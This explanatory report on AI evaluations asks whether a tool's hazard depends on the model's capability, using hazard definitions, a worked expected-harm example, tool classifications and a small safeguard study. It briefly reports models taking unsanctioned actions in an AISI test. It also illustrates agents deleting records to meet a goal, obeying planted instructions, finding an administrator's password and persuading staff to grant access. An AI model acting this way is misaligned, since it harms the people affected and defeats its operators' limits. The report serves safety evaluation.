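# Whether a tool's hazard depends on the capability of the AI model that holds it, and how evaluations can measure this

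## Tools, capability and hazard in AI evaluations

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Many evaluations now give the system tools, such as a web browser, an internet connection or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). If the system then does something harmful, the evaluators have to decide whether the result reflects the tools, the model or the combination of the two.

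In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models the same live internet access and traced unsanctioned actions against real targets to two of them, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. This suggests that the danger of internet access depends on the model. AISI also concluded that evaluators should have to justify internet access rather than grant it by default, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports. That rule applies to the access itself, whichever model gets it. The rule is compatible with the test result, but whether internet access is hazardous depends partly on what "hazardous" means, so the term needs to be defined before the evidence is considered.

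### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines an AI model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight.

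Producing text does not send an email or delete a file. What turns the model into an agent is a loop, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer describes each available tool (its name, what it does, what inputs it takes) in the text that the model reads, together with the task.
2. The model generates more text. Part of it may be a proposed call: the name of a tool and the inputs for it, in a format that other software can recognise.
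3. The surrounding software, which developers call a scaffold or harness, picks out the call and executes it. It can also refuse the call, or ask a person first.
4. The software adds the result (a web page, a list of files, an error message) to the text, and the model generates again.

The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a call, or when the budget of time or computing runs out.

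The model never accesses the network directly. It proposes calls, and software carries out those allowed by rules that somebody wrote. A tool does nothing until a model proposes a call, and models differ greatly in the calls they propose. Given the same shell, one model lists a few directories and stalls at the first error message, while another uses the message to work out which program is missing and writes it.

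The boundary of an AI system is partly a matter of choice. Song and colleagues point out that an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons can count as part of the system or as an outside control on it. The scaffold raises the same difficulty. Tests of "the model" almost always run it inside a particular scaffold with particular tools, and changing either can change the score substantially.

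### Tool, environment, affordance, capability, propensity

A *tool* is software or a service, such as a search engine or a payment function, that a model can call to get information or act. The *environment* is the files, machines, accounts and people that those calls can reach. A shell on a disconnected laptop and a shell on a hospital's server are the same tool in two environments. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) distinguishes simulated environments, which have controlled boundaries and a state that the operator can often reset. It treats an agent's efficacy as depending on its capabilities within a particular environment.

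An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to an AI system, including tools, network access, computing power and permissions. This definition broadly follows *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In one of its examples, access to cloud account creation lets a system allocate resources to itself; without that access, the system cannot use whatever skill it has at doing so. The *Playbook* counts permissions separately. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read the posts but lack permission to publish, or have permission to publish but no access to the site. This report counts permissions as affordances, but only if the software enforces them, because a prompt asking the model not to publish does not remove the opportunity to publish.

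Affordances are the opportunities to act that are available to a model, whether or not it uses them. A scoring guide in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) rates test scenarios from 1, for a purely advisory conversation, to 10, for broad and direct power to act. The grader is instructed to ignore whether the model took any of the opportunities.

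*Capability* is what a model can do when it tries. Stix and colleagues define it by performance under ideal conditions, with sufficient resources and the best possible elicitation. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the most out of a model through prompts, software, tools and computing budget. *Propensity* is how likely a model is to attempt a given behaviour in given conditions. If an evaluator asks a model to write a program that exploits a known flaw in a web server, and the program works, the model has that capability. This test does not measure the model's propensity to write such a program unasked as a step towards finishing another job.

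Sources differ on whether access to a tool counts as a capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists "Internet & Search Access" among an agent's capabilities. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI models can sign, classes the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance. The EU's division is more useful here because an operator can withdraw access by changing a configuration file, but the model keeps its ability to use the tool and can do so again as soon as someone else connects it.

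A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system can do things that could cause serious harm. CSIS, a Washington think tank, frames the question in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. Alignment evaluations instead test whether the system reliably behaves as intended, and a model can pass either kind of evaluation and fail the other.

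According to CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not enough by itself. In one biology study that CSIS describes, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. That result covered only the written protocols. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, researchers found no significant effect of AI assistance on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The models in that trial dated from mid-2025, so the null result may not hold for current ones. Still, the two studies show why an evaluation has to specify the harmful outcome, the people involved and the obstacles that remain.

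### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers separated the source of a danger from its likelihood long before language models could use tools. The standard reference is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury to people, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk is the probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity. That probability depends on how exposed people or property are to the hazard, whether an event occurs that can cause harm (a hazardous event), and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

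On a table saw, for example, the blade is the hazard. Exposure is the time someone spends working near it, a slipping hand is the hazardous event, and a brake that stops the blade on contact with skin limits the harm. An apprentice runs a higher risk than a master carpenter, although the hazard is the same for both.

If this engineering view is applied to AI, a shell is a hazard whichever model holds it, and only the risk varies from model to model. Established usage supports this view well. The IEC (2013) notes in its vocabulary that a hazard is named for its origin or the expected harm, as in "electric shock hazard". That name doesn't mention the person who might get the shock. The UK's product-safety regulator, OPSS, uses "hazard" broadly enough to cover products, substances, processes and premises. ISO/IEC also define a vulnerable consumer as someone at greater risk, not someone facing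 a greater hazard.

There is also a practical argument for treating the tool as the hazard, which is that an operator can then eliminate the hazard by removing the tool. ISO/IEC rank design changes of that kind ahead of guards and warnings because guards fail and people do not always follow instructions.

The same guide is less clear-cut in its introduction, which says that hazards "can vary significantly depending on the end user". That remark deserves more weight for AI tools than was probably intended. A saw blade roughly limits how severe an injury it can cause, and the user's skill mostly affects how likely the injury is. A shell by itself sets no comparable limit. With one model, the worst realistic outcome may be some deleted files, while another model in the same environment may be able to use the same shell to break into other machines. The model holding the tool therefore affects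 the kind and severity of the possible harm as well as its probability.

An engineer could fairly reply that a shell is a hazard with a very wide range of possible severities, but the word "hazard" then conveys little information. ISO/IEC state that all products and systems include hazards. If every tool is a hazard, calling live internet access a hazard does not distinguish it from a calculator, and only the estimate of risk is informative.

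This report therefore defines hazard relative to the model. *A tool's hazard to a given model* means the harm that becomes possible or more likely when that model holds the tool. (The harm falls on people, property or the environment, not on the model.) A hazard whose size depends on the model's capability is a *capability-relative hazard*. *Risk* keeps its engineering meaning, the probability of harm combined with its severity, and always refers to a stated setting, which includes the users, the safeguards and the amount of use. Because "hazard" here includes some of what an engineer would call risk, anyone comparing an AI evaluation with a product-safety document has to translate between the two usages.

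EU texts are closer to the engineer's usage. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act treats systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, and lists "its access to tools" among the factors that influence them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* describes a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to such risk "alone or in combination with other factors", and lists access to tools as one such source. This wording leaves open whether access to tools could ever be enough alone.

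The choice of usage changes how an evaluator words a finding. Suppose an evaluator gives a shell to models A and B, and only B breaks into a neighbouring machine. In the engineer's usage, the evaluator would write that the shell is a hazard and that the risk was higher with B. In the relative usage, the evaluator would write that the shell made a break-in possible with B, and that they observed no break-in with A. If a developer then releases model C, a reader of the first report already knows to treat C's shell as a hazard, though not how serious the risk is. The second report correctly gives no verdict on C, so somebody has to run the test again.

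The opposite mistake is to conclude from A's result that "the shell is safe". ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective where it adds no information, because readers take it as an assurance of freedom from risk. They prefer "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering". The equivalent for A would be to state what the evaluator saw and in what conditions, for instance that the model changed no files outside its own directory in fifty runs without network access.

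### Three routes to harm through a tool

We can know that a model with a tool could cause harm without knowing how. For example, an agent that manages appointments for a clinic might have tools to send email and to read and edit the patient database.

A model may pursue a harmful outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. For example, a clinic's managers might ask an agent to reduce the number of missed appointments, and the agent might delete the records of missed appointments. Stix and colleagues use *misalignment* for cases in which a system's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what people intended.

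The model may also make a mistake without pursuing any unintended goal, such as wiping the live database because it takes it for a test copy. Stix and colleagues put failures without misalignment in a separate category, pure malfunction, and argue that they might still occasionally occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem. In their example, from the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3, a user asked what a rare string of characters referred to, and the model explained the word "distribute" instead. Such an error is only a curiosity in a chat window, but an error of the same kind could become an action in a loop that executes whatever the model proposes.

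In the third route, an outsider plants instructions in material that a tool will bring back to the model. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection* because the attacker never talks to the model directly. For example, a patient's email might contain a passage telling the agent to forward the clinic's address list, and the agent does so. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the security risks that set AI apart from other software. The attack can work because tool results and the operator's instructions reach the model as text in the same stream, and the model may fail to tell them apart.

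Tests need to distinguish between the causes of damage, even though a wiped database is the same loss whatever the cause. A forum post, *AI Safety*, makes roughly the case for setting causes aside when dealing with hidden weaknesses in code that a model has written. The weakness might come from a misaligned model, a jailbroken one (a model that someone has talked out of its safeguards) or an honest error, and the post recommends concentrating on the pathway they all share. This is good advice for designing safeguards, because a database account without deletion rights prevents the deletion in every case. But instructing a model to do damage tests only its capability, and will miss a model that does damage by accident. Testing whether an outsider could cause damage through the model requires planting hostile text and observing what the model does with it.

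The routes can also be hard to tell apart afterwards. If an agent attacks a real company while treating it as part of an exercise, the attack is deliberate but the agent is mistaken about the target. In its 2026 case, AISI could not yet establish to what extent its agents had believed their targets were fictional.

Finally, people can misuse a model that has tools. Suppose a clinic employee asks the agent for a neighbour's medical record, and the agent fetches it. The model pursued no goal of its own, made no error, and took its instructions from an authorised user. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate human misuse from autonomous misalignment and observe that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. The hazard then depends on the person as well as on the model and the tool. CSIS stresses that the same model creates very different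 levels of risk when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state programme, because each starts with different skills, materials and access, and the model supplies only some of what they lack.

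## How a tool's hazard varies with the model's capability

The psychologist James Gibson argued in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) that what an object makes possible depends on who is using it. He coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse, and a person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube. An engineer can measure how much weight a surface bears without knowing who will stand on it, but whether the surface can support an animal also depends on the animal.

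Gibson also held that affordances do not change with the animal's needs. A postbox is a place to post letters for anyone who can write one, including people with nothing to post today. An affordance in his sense depends on what an agent can do, regardless of what it currently wants, which is close to the distinction between capability and propensity.

Warren, in *Perceiving affordances* (1984), turned the idea into a measurement. He showed short and tall people steps of different heights and asked which ones they could climb. He then looked for the height that people judged climbable half of the time. The tall group accepted higher steps, as one would expect. When Warren divided the heights by leg length, however, the difference between the groups disappeared. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, people judged a step climbable if it was lower than 0.88 of their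 own leg length. That is about 70 cm for someone with 80 cm legs and 79 cm for someone with 90 cm legs, so "is a 75 cm step climbable?" has no answer until we know whose legs are involved. (These were judgements and not climbs, although Warren also predicted the boundary from a biomechanical model.)

Psychologists still disagree about whether an affordance is a property of the environment, which the animal's abilities complement, as Turvey holds, or a relation between the environment and those abilities, as Chemero holds. This resembles the disagreement over whether a shell is a hazard in itself. The choice of view makes little difference to measurement, because on either one we have to know the animal's abilities to predict what will happen.

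Gibson's affordances also seem to be all or nothing. Pan (2026), in *Affordances Theory*, points out that this leaves a grey area, such as a staircase that someone can climb only with great effort. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a curve showing how likely someone is to succeed. They recorded how often people could walk through doorways of different widths without turning their shoulders. A narrow-shouldered woman managed it half of the time at 46.6 cm, and a broad-shouldered man at 55.2 cm. For both, the success rate rose over a range of widths. Researchers have set the threshold for an affordance at 50%, 67% or 75% success, a choice that Franchak and Adolph call arbitrary. The shallower the curve, the more this choice matters. Anyone who calls internet access hazardous "above" some level of capability implicitly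 assumes that the hazard rises steeply with capability.

### What a model can do, can do now, and could come to do

AI researchers use the word "affordance" a little differently from Gibson. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from Apollo Research, uses it as this report does, for whatever is available to a system. By this definition, a shell is an affordance for every model that has one, even one that can't use it. In Gibson's sense, the shell would give that model almost no affordances.

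Because their definition leaves out the agent's abilities, Sharkey and colleagues bring these back in by distinguishing three kinds of capability:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot whose files sit in cold storage is still absolutely capable of chatting.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A system that could browse the web, but has no internet connection, is not contextually capable of browsing.
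- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web it could find a calculator and use that.

A tool's hazard includes what the model can reach through it. A browser lets a model use any web service it can find and operate. Coding agents can also build tools for other agents, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, warns that this expands what agents can do without human effort. A list of the tools a developer gives a model may therefore be nearly complete for a weak model but omit much of what a strong one can use.

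The definition of absolute capability is too broad, because "any hypothetical set of affordances" includes tools that do the whole task. If somebody builds a service that breaks into any server named in a single call, every model that can make that call has the absolute capability to break into servers. To keep the term useful, an evaluator would have to specify which tools count.

Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and available affordances as *orthogonal*, meaning that one can change without the other. Connecting a model to a browser expands its contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute ones. Training a model on a fixed body of text does roughly the reverse. They recommend more auditing as either absolute capabilities or affordances increase, and want developers to submit any proposed change in affordances to an audit.

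A model's tools and its capability are orthogonal, so evaluators can list the tools without knowing how capable the model is. This does not let them work out the harm by assessing the tool and the model separately and adding up the results. The width and height of a rectangle are also orthogonal, but an extra centimetre of width adds more area to a tall rectangle than to a short one.

A system's affordances and its absolute capabilities are only approximately independent, partly for reasons that Sharkey and colleagues give. Highly capable systems are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves elsewhere, so high capability may bring affordances that nobody intended. A system with only a terminal for talking to researchers might persuade them to give it internet access. In addition, a developer who connects a tool usually adds instructions for it to the text that the model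 reads. Sharkey and colleagues say that such text, for example documentation for offensive cyber software, can change a system's absolute capabilities. By their account, then, giving a system a tool with its instructions can change both its affordances and its absolute capabilities.

### Expected harm and marginal hazard

To say how much a tool contributes, we need a formula for harm. A simple one, for a single occasion on which the harm could occur, is:

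expected harm = probability of an attempt × probability of success given an attempt × severity

An "attempt" here means that the model starts the harmful action for any reason, including by mistake. The probability of success depends on the model, the tools and the environment. Severity is the average harm if the action succeeds.

Risk modellers multiply similar factors to estimate the harm from people who misuse AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for attacks without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) names the ways AI can raise the result: more attacks ("volume uplift"), attacks that succeed more often ("efficacy uplift"), and larger or better defended victims ("target uplift").

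The *marginal hazard* of a tool comes from a similar subtraction, for one model with and without the tool:

marginal hazard = expected harm with the tool − expected harm without it

The baseline here, though, is the same AI model without the tool, whereas in the misuse models it is an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. A strong model might add a great deal of harm compared with no AI, and giving it a shell might add very little more.

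The numbers multiplied in such products are often guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses experts' estimates of how results on tests such as benchmarks should change each factor, and fits a probability distribution to the experts' uncertainty. Repeatedly drawing values from these distributions produces a range of possible totals. The range shows how uncertain the total is, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

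Multiplying a model's success rate in a capability test by how often it attempts an attack can also understate the hazard. In the test, the evaluator tells the model to make the attempt every time, but a model acting on its own may wait for a good opportunity. Suppose that a server is poorly defended half of the time, and that attacks succeed 90% of the time then and 10% of the time otherwise. The test will show a 50% success rate. If the model attacks on a fifth of the occasions when the server is poorly defended and never otherwise, its overall attempt rate is 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives a 5% chance of a break-in per occasion, but the true figure is 9%, because the model attacks only when its success rate is 90%.

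### A worked example

Suppose that a harmful task has difficulty *d* and a model has capability *c*, on the same scale, and that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c* − *d*)))

where exp is the exponential function. The formula gives an S-shaped curve much like the ones for doorways. A model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half of the time. (How to estimate *c* and *d* from test results is a subject for a later section.) Now suppose that a tool makes the task easier, lowering *d* from 4 to 1. For three models, the results are:

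| Capability *c* | Success without the tool | Success with the tool | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

If each model makes one attempt and a success costs the victim £1 million, the tool's marginal hazard is about £45,000 for the weak model, £612,000 for the middle one and £113,000 for the strong one. The expected harm with the tool rises with capability, from £47,000 to £993,000, but the marginal hazard rises and then falls, peaking at *c* = 2.5, halfway between the two difficulties. This is because the weak model usually fails even with the tool, and the strong model usually succeeds without it.

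The low figure for the strong model means that withholding the tool is a poor safeguard against that model. An operator who withholds it still faces an expected loss of £881,000 and so needs a different safeguard.

How far does the peak in the middle depend on the assumptions? Quite a lot, it turns out.

The example assumes that the model has another way to do the harm, but often it has none. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that tools may supply functions that a model cannot perform internally. For example, a model with no connection to a database cannot delete anything in it. If no model succeeds without the tool, the tool's contribution equals the "with the tool" column, which keeps rising with capability. The contribution peaks and then falls only if strong models can gain access to the database another way, for instance by persuading someone to connect them.

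The example also holds severity constant across models. With more capable models, target uplift may be the larger effect, because breaking into a bank does more damage than breaking into a small shop's website. If a typical success causes £1 million of damage with the weak model, £10 million with the middle one and £100 million with the strong one, the tool adds roughly £45,000, £6 million and £11 million of expected damage, respectively. The tool then matters most for the strong model, although it raises that model's success rate by only 11 percentage points.

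Repeated attempts move the peak in the other direction, toward weaker models. Suppose that each model gets 50 independent tries, needs only one success and faces no consequences for failure. The tool then raises the weak model's chance of succeeding at least once from 0.12 to 0.91, while the middle model is almost certain to succeed with or without it. These assumptions are generous, because real defenders notice failures and a model that fails for lack of skill will often fail in the same way again. Still, a tool that looks almost useless to a weak model in a single trial may be useful when a thousand copies of that model try.

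Finally, a tool might change how often a model attempts a harm, and a small change in that rate can easily outweigh the tool's whole effect on the success rate. If the strong model attempts the £1 million harm on 1% of occasions with or without the tool, the tool adds about £1,100 of expected harm per occasion. If having the tool raises the attempt rate to 2%, it adds about £11,000.

### The answer depends on the scale

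The tool's effect in the example can also be measured in odds. The *odds* of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. With the formula above, the log-odds equal *c* − *d*. The tool lowers *d* by 3, so it raises the log-odds by 3 and multiplies the odds by about 20 for every model, weak or strong.

Whether the tool's effect depends on capability is a matter of how the effect is measured, and the following four measures all correctly describe the same six probabilities. The increase in the probability of success is greatest for the middle model. The proportional increase is greatest for the weak model, whose success rate goes up 19-fold, while the strong model's goes up by 13%. The tool cuts the strong model's failure rate by a factor of 18 and hardly changes the weak model's. The effect on the log-odds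 scale is the same for all three models.

The plain difference in the probability of success is the right measure for deciding who should have a tool. Expected harm is proportional to that probability, so each extra percentage point adds the same expected loss whatever the starting probability. On this measure, a tool's effect clearly varies with capability.

Log-odds are better suited to prediction than the plain increase in probability. If the tool adds 3 to every model's log-odds of success, an evaluator who has measured this once can apply it to the next model. A new model that succeeds half of the time without the tool should succeed about 95% of the time with it. The evaluator can't reuse the increase in probability this way, because it depends on how often each model succeeds without the tool.

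The example assumes a constant effect, but real tools may not behave that way. A model that cannot write a valid command gets no help from a shell. Sharkey and colleagues thought that the systems of their time were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding, but that slightly more capable ones might do so. If so, the tool lowers the difficulty more for more capable models, and its effect varies on the log-odds scale as well.

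If a tool raises one model's chance of success and leaves another's unchanged, the two effects differ on every scale, because an effect of zero is zero on all of them. The claim that a tool is hazardous only for models above some level of capability, taken literally, describes this case, and evidence can support or refute it. The claim that a tool is more hazardous for capable models is weaker, and anyone who makes it should say which scale they mean.

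### Harms that take skill and harms that don't

Many harms take little ingenuity to cause, unlike the one in the worked example. Deleting a database can take one short command, and a model that can call the tool at all will rarely fail at it. The same is true of making a single payment or sending an email to the wrong person. *How are AI agents used?* attributes incidents with AI agents to the agents' access to tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases. It adds that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency can cause an immediate and irreversible loss.

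The more steps a harm requires, the more its likelihood depends on the model's capability. If three models get a typical step right 50%, 90% and 99% of the time, the strongest is about twice as likely as the weakest to cause a harm that takes one step. That difference disappears if the step is as easy as running a delete command, because all three models would almost always succeed. For a harm that takes ten typical steps in a row, their success rates are about 0.1%, 35% and 90%, so the strongest is roughly 900 times as likely as the weakest to cause it. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the models cannot go back and correct mistakes. In practice they often can, which helps the more capable models most.

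Whether capability matters for a deliberate harm depends largely on how many steps the harm takes and how difficult they are. Breaking into a company's network through a shell takes a long series of steps, many of which can go wrong, so the hazard rises steeply with capability. Deliberately deleting inconvenient records takes one step, so once a model can operate the tool, greater capability adds little to the hazard. Models may still differ in propensity, with one much more inclined than another to delete records, and a ranking by capability would not reveal that difference.

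The capability needed to cause harm also varies when a person misuses the model. The clinic employee who asks for a neighbour's medical record needs an agent that can run one search, which nearly every model can do. Someone with no technical training who wants to attack a hospital's network needs a model that can supply almost all of the skill.

The hazard from mistakes may instead fall as the model becomes more capable. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* lists insufficient capability as a risk because a model may misinterpret its instructions, mishandle unusual cases or fail to notice that a situation is unsafe. Gibson's chapter describes a similar human error, in which a man mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. An agent that wipes a live database because it mistook it for a test copy makes much the same error, and a more capable agent would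 probably do so less often. However, the framework's list is a judgement about what can go wrong, and it doesn't measure how fast such errors decline as capability increases.

Accidents may not decline smoothly as models improve. A very weak model may stall before it reaches the database, so the most dangerous model could be one that is competent enough to act but not competent enough to check. Operators also give more work to models they trust. Suppose that a mediocre model wipes the wrong database once in 100 clean-up jobs and a good one once in 10,000. Over 1,000 jobs each, the expected number of accidents is ten for the mediocre model and 0.1 for the good one. If the operator trusts the good model enough to give it 200,000 jobs, the expected number rises to 20, which is twice the mediocre model's total even though the hazard per job is 100 times lower.

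The effect of capability is harder to predict for planted instructions. For the attack to work, the model has to treat a passage in a patient's email as an order and then carry it out. Forwarding an address list takes one call, so carrying out that order hardly depends on capability. Only tests can show whether more capable models are easier or harder to fool, because they may be better at recognising that a patient has no authority to give them orders, but they are also better at following any order they accept. If the planted order is itself difficult, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in the clinic's network, the hazard should rise with capability once the model has been fooled.

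A tool is therefore well described as "hazardous only relative to capability" when the harm requires a chain of difficult steps and the tool opens up or shortens that chain. Attacks on defended computer systems are the clearest case. The description fits poorly when a single easy call does the damage, and for mistakes, the hazard may well fall as capability rises. A model can use a shell to break into another machine, delete a directory on purpose or delete one by accident, so whether a shell's hazard depends on capability varies with the harm being considered.

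Permissions can also move a harm from one category to another. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that read-only access to a database prevents an agent from modifying it directly, but the agent may still cause harm if its output influences people or goes to systems with broader permissions. Any model with full access can delete the patient records. If access is read-only, a weak model can't delete them, but a strong one might find an administrator's password in a configuration file or write a convincing request to a staff member who has one. The restriction removes most of the danger of accidents and simple misuse. The remaining danger comes mainly from capable models, so an evaluator who tested the restricted database only with a weak model would probably miss it.

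## Classifying tools without reference to the model

We could rate each tool once, by what it lets any holder do, instead of measuring its hazard separately for each model. A function that deletes database records would be rated dangerous and one that looks up train times harmless, whichever model calls them.

Classifying tools without reference to the model has strong practical advantages. An operator who connects a payment function to an agent can read the function's description before any money moves. The operator may not know how capable the model is, may replace it next month, and can't rule out that it will make a mistake or obey a planted instruction. A rule based only on the payment function applies in all of these cases.

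### A classification of 177,000 tools

The study *How are AI agents used?* classifies 177,436 tools in this way. Developers published them between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to agents. The tools come from 19,388 MCP servers, which are the programs developers package them in.

The study sorts tools by *direct impact*. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. It also sorts them by *generality*. A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's payment service, while a general-purpose tool gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole computer. The study then ranks tools by how much they expand what an agent can do, without taking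 the model into account. General-purpose action tools rank highest, followed by narrow-purpose action tools and then all other tools.

The study assigns each tool a *task domain* by matching it to an entry in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. O\*NET also surveys workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money, and the study uses the answers to estimate a tool's stakes. This estimate is crude, because a tool for a high-stakes occupation may do a low-stakes part of the work. The medical tools in the dataset, for instance, can process images but not authorise prescriptions.

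Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels from the tools' documentation. To check them, 14 people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning each labelled a sample of 100 tools or servers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of labels for direct impact, 78% for task domain and 72% for generality. Claude labelled about 21% of the servers general-purpose, so a person who answered "narrow-purpose" every time would have matched it on about 79% of a random sample, which is higher than the 72% agreement in the check. The generality label, which separates a browser from a single-purpose payment function, is therefore the least reliable of the three.

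About half of the published tools are for perception, 36% for action and 13% for reasoning. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of them. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and general-purpose tools from 41% to 50%. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But downloads are only a rough guide to use. The study had download figures for 3,854 servers, and it counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, regardless of how often agents call each tool, if at all.

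### Least privilege

Computer security has long had a rule for granting access that doesn't depend on anyone's skill. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and user should have only the access needed to do the job. For example, a clinic's agent that sends appointment reminders should be able to read appointment times and send emails, but not delete patient records, because its job doesn't require that.

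Applying the rule to tools requires ranking them by privilege. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, rated 3,600 tools on a scale from 1, for public read-only operations, to 5, for destructive or security-critical ones. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, labelled 3,264 tools "read", "write" or "administer" and gave each a privilege cost from 1 to 10. A language model drafted their labels, and an independent rater who checked a sample of 150 tools agreed with the class of 82% of them. In most of the disagreements, the rater chose "administer" instead of "write". Classes like these seem reasonably repeatable, but agreement between raters doesn't show that the labels predict harm.

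Many agents get far more access than the rule allows. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that offers the same tools in every session by default. Sidik and Rokach report that an agent summarising a document had 15 times as many tools as it needed, based on a single session in which it had 15 tools and used one. In a second session, their software hid all but four tools, and they give the new ratio as one to one. That is correct only if the agent used all four. If it again used one, the ratio was four to one.

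But the original figure does not seem to be a fluke. When Sidik and Rokach ran 100 harmless tasks without restrictions, the agent had 13 tools on average and called about one per task.

Still, having 15 times as many tools doesn't mean 15 times the hazard. Sidik and Rokach classed six of the 15 tools as dangerous, but their ratio weights all tools equally, so hiding a memory-search function improves it as much as hiding the shell. The ratio also relies on hindsight, since the next document might contain a link that the agent has to follow.

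### What 80 runs can show

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) tested what an agent does when it has more access than its task requires. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, sending web requests and running an automated pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one, for a total of 80 runs, and counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the scope of its task.

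| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without safeguard | Unsafe runs with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the shell although file tools would do | List of permitted tools | 4 of 10 (17–69%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) |
| A file contains planted instructions | Filter on file contents | 9 of 10 (60–98%) | 5 of 10 (24–76%) |
| Secrets are stored where shell commands can read them | Removal of the secrets | 10 of 10 (72–100%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) |
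| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check on scripts | 10 of 10 (72–100%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) |

Goel reports only the percentages. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which Parkinson and colleagues use because it works well for small samples. The intervals are so wide that even where Goel saw no unsafe runs, the true rate could be as high as 28%.

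With ten runs per condition, the experiment gives strong evidence for the safeguards in the last two scenarios but only weak evidence for the other two. If a safeguard made no difference, a complete reversal between the two sets of runs would happen by chance about once in 92,000 experiments. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 14% of the time for the planted instructions and 9% of the time for the unnecessary use of the shell, even if the safeguards did nothing.

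These calculations account only for random variation between repeated runs of the same scenario. Goel built the scenarios to illustrate particular risks and warns that the rates apply only to this setup. "Unsafe" also covers behaviour of very different severity. In the first scenario, for example, the agent used a more powerful tool than it needed but leaked no secrets. The experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether a more or less capable one would have behaved differently. It does show that changing the agent's surroundings can prevent some harms without anyone estimating what the model can do.

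### Arguments for fixed classes, and their costs

The most practical argument for fixed classes is that they don't require estimating a model's capability. Testing each of the 177,436 tools with eight models would take about 1.4 million tests, at one task per tool. Reading the tools' descriptions takes much less work. Fixed classes also give people a common vocabulary. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests this could help researchers and users report flaws and incidents by category of tool.

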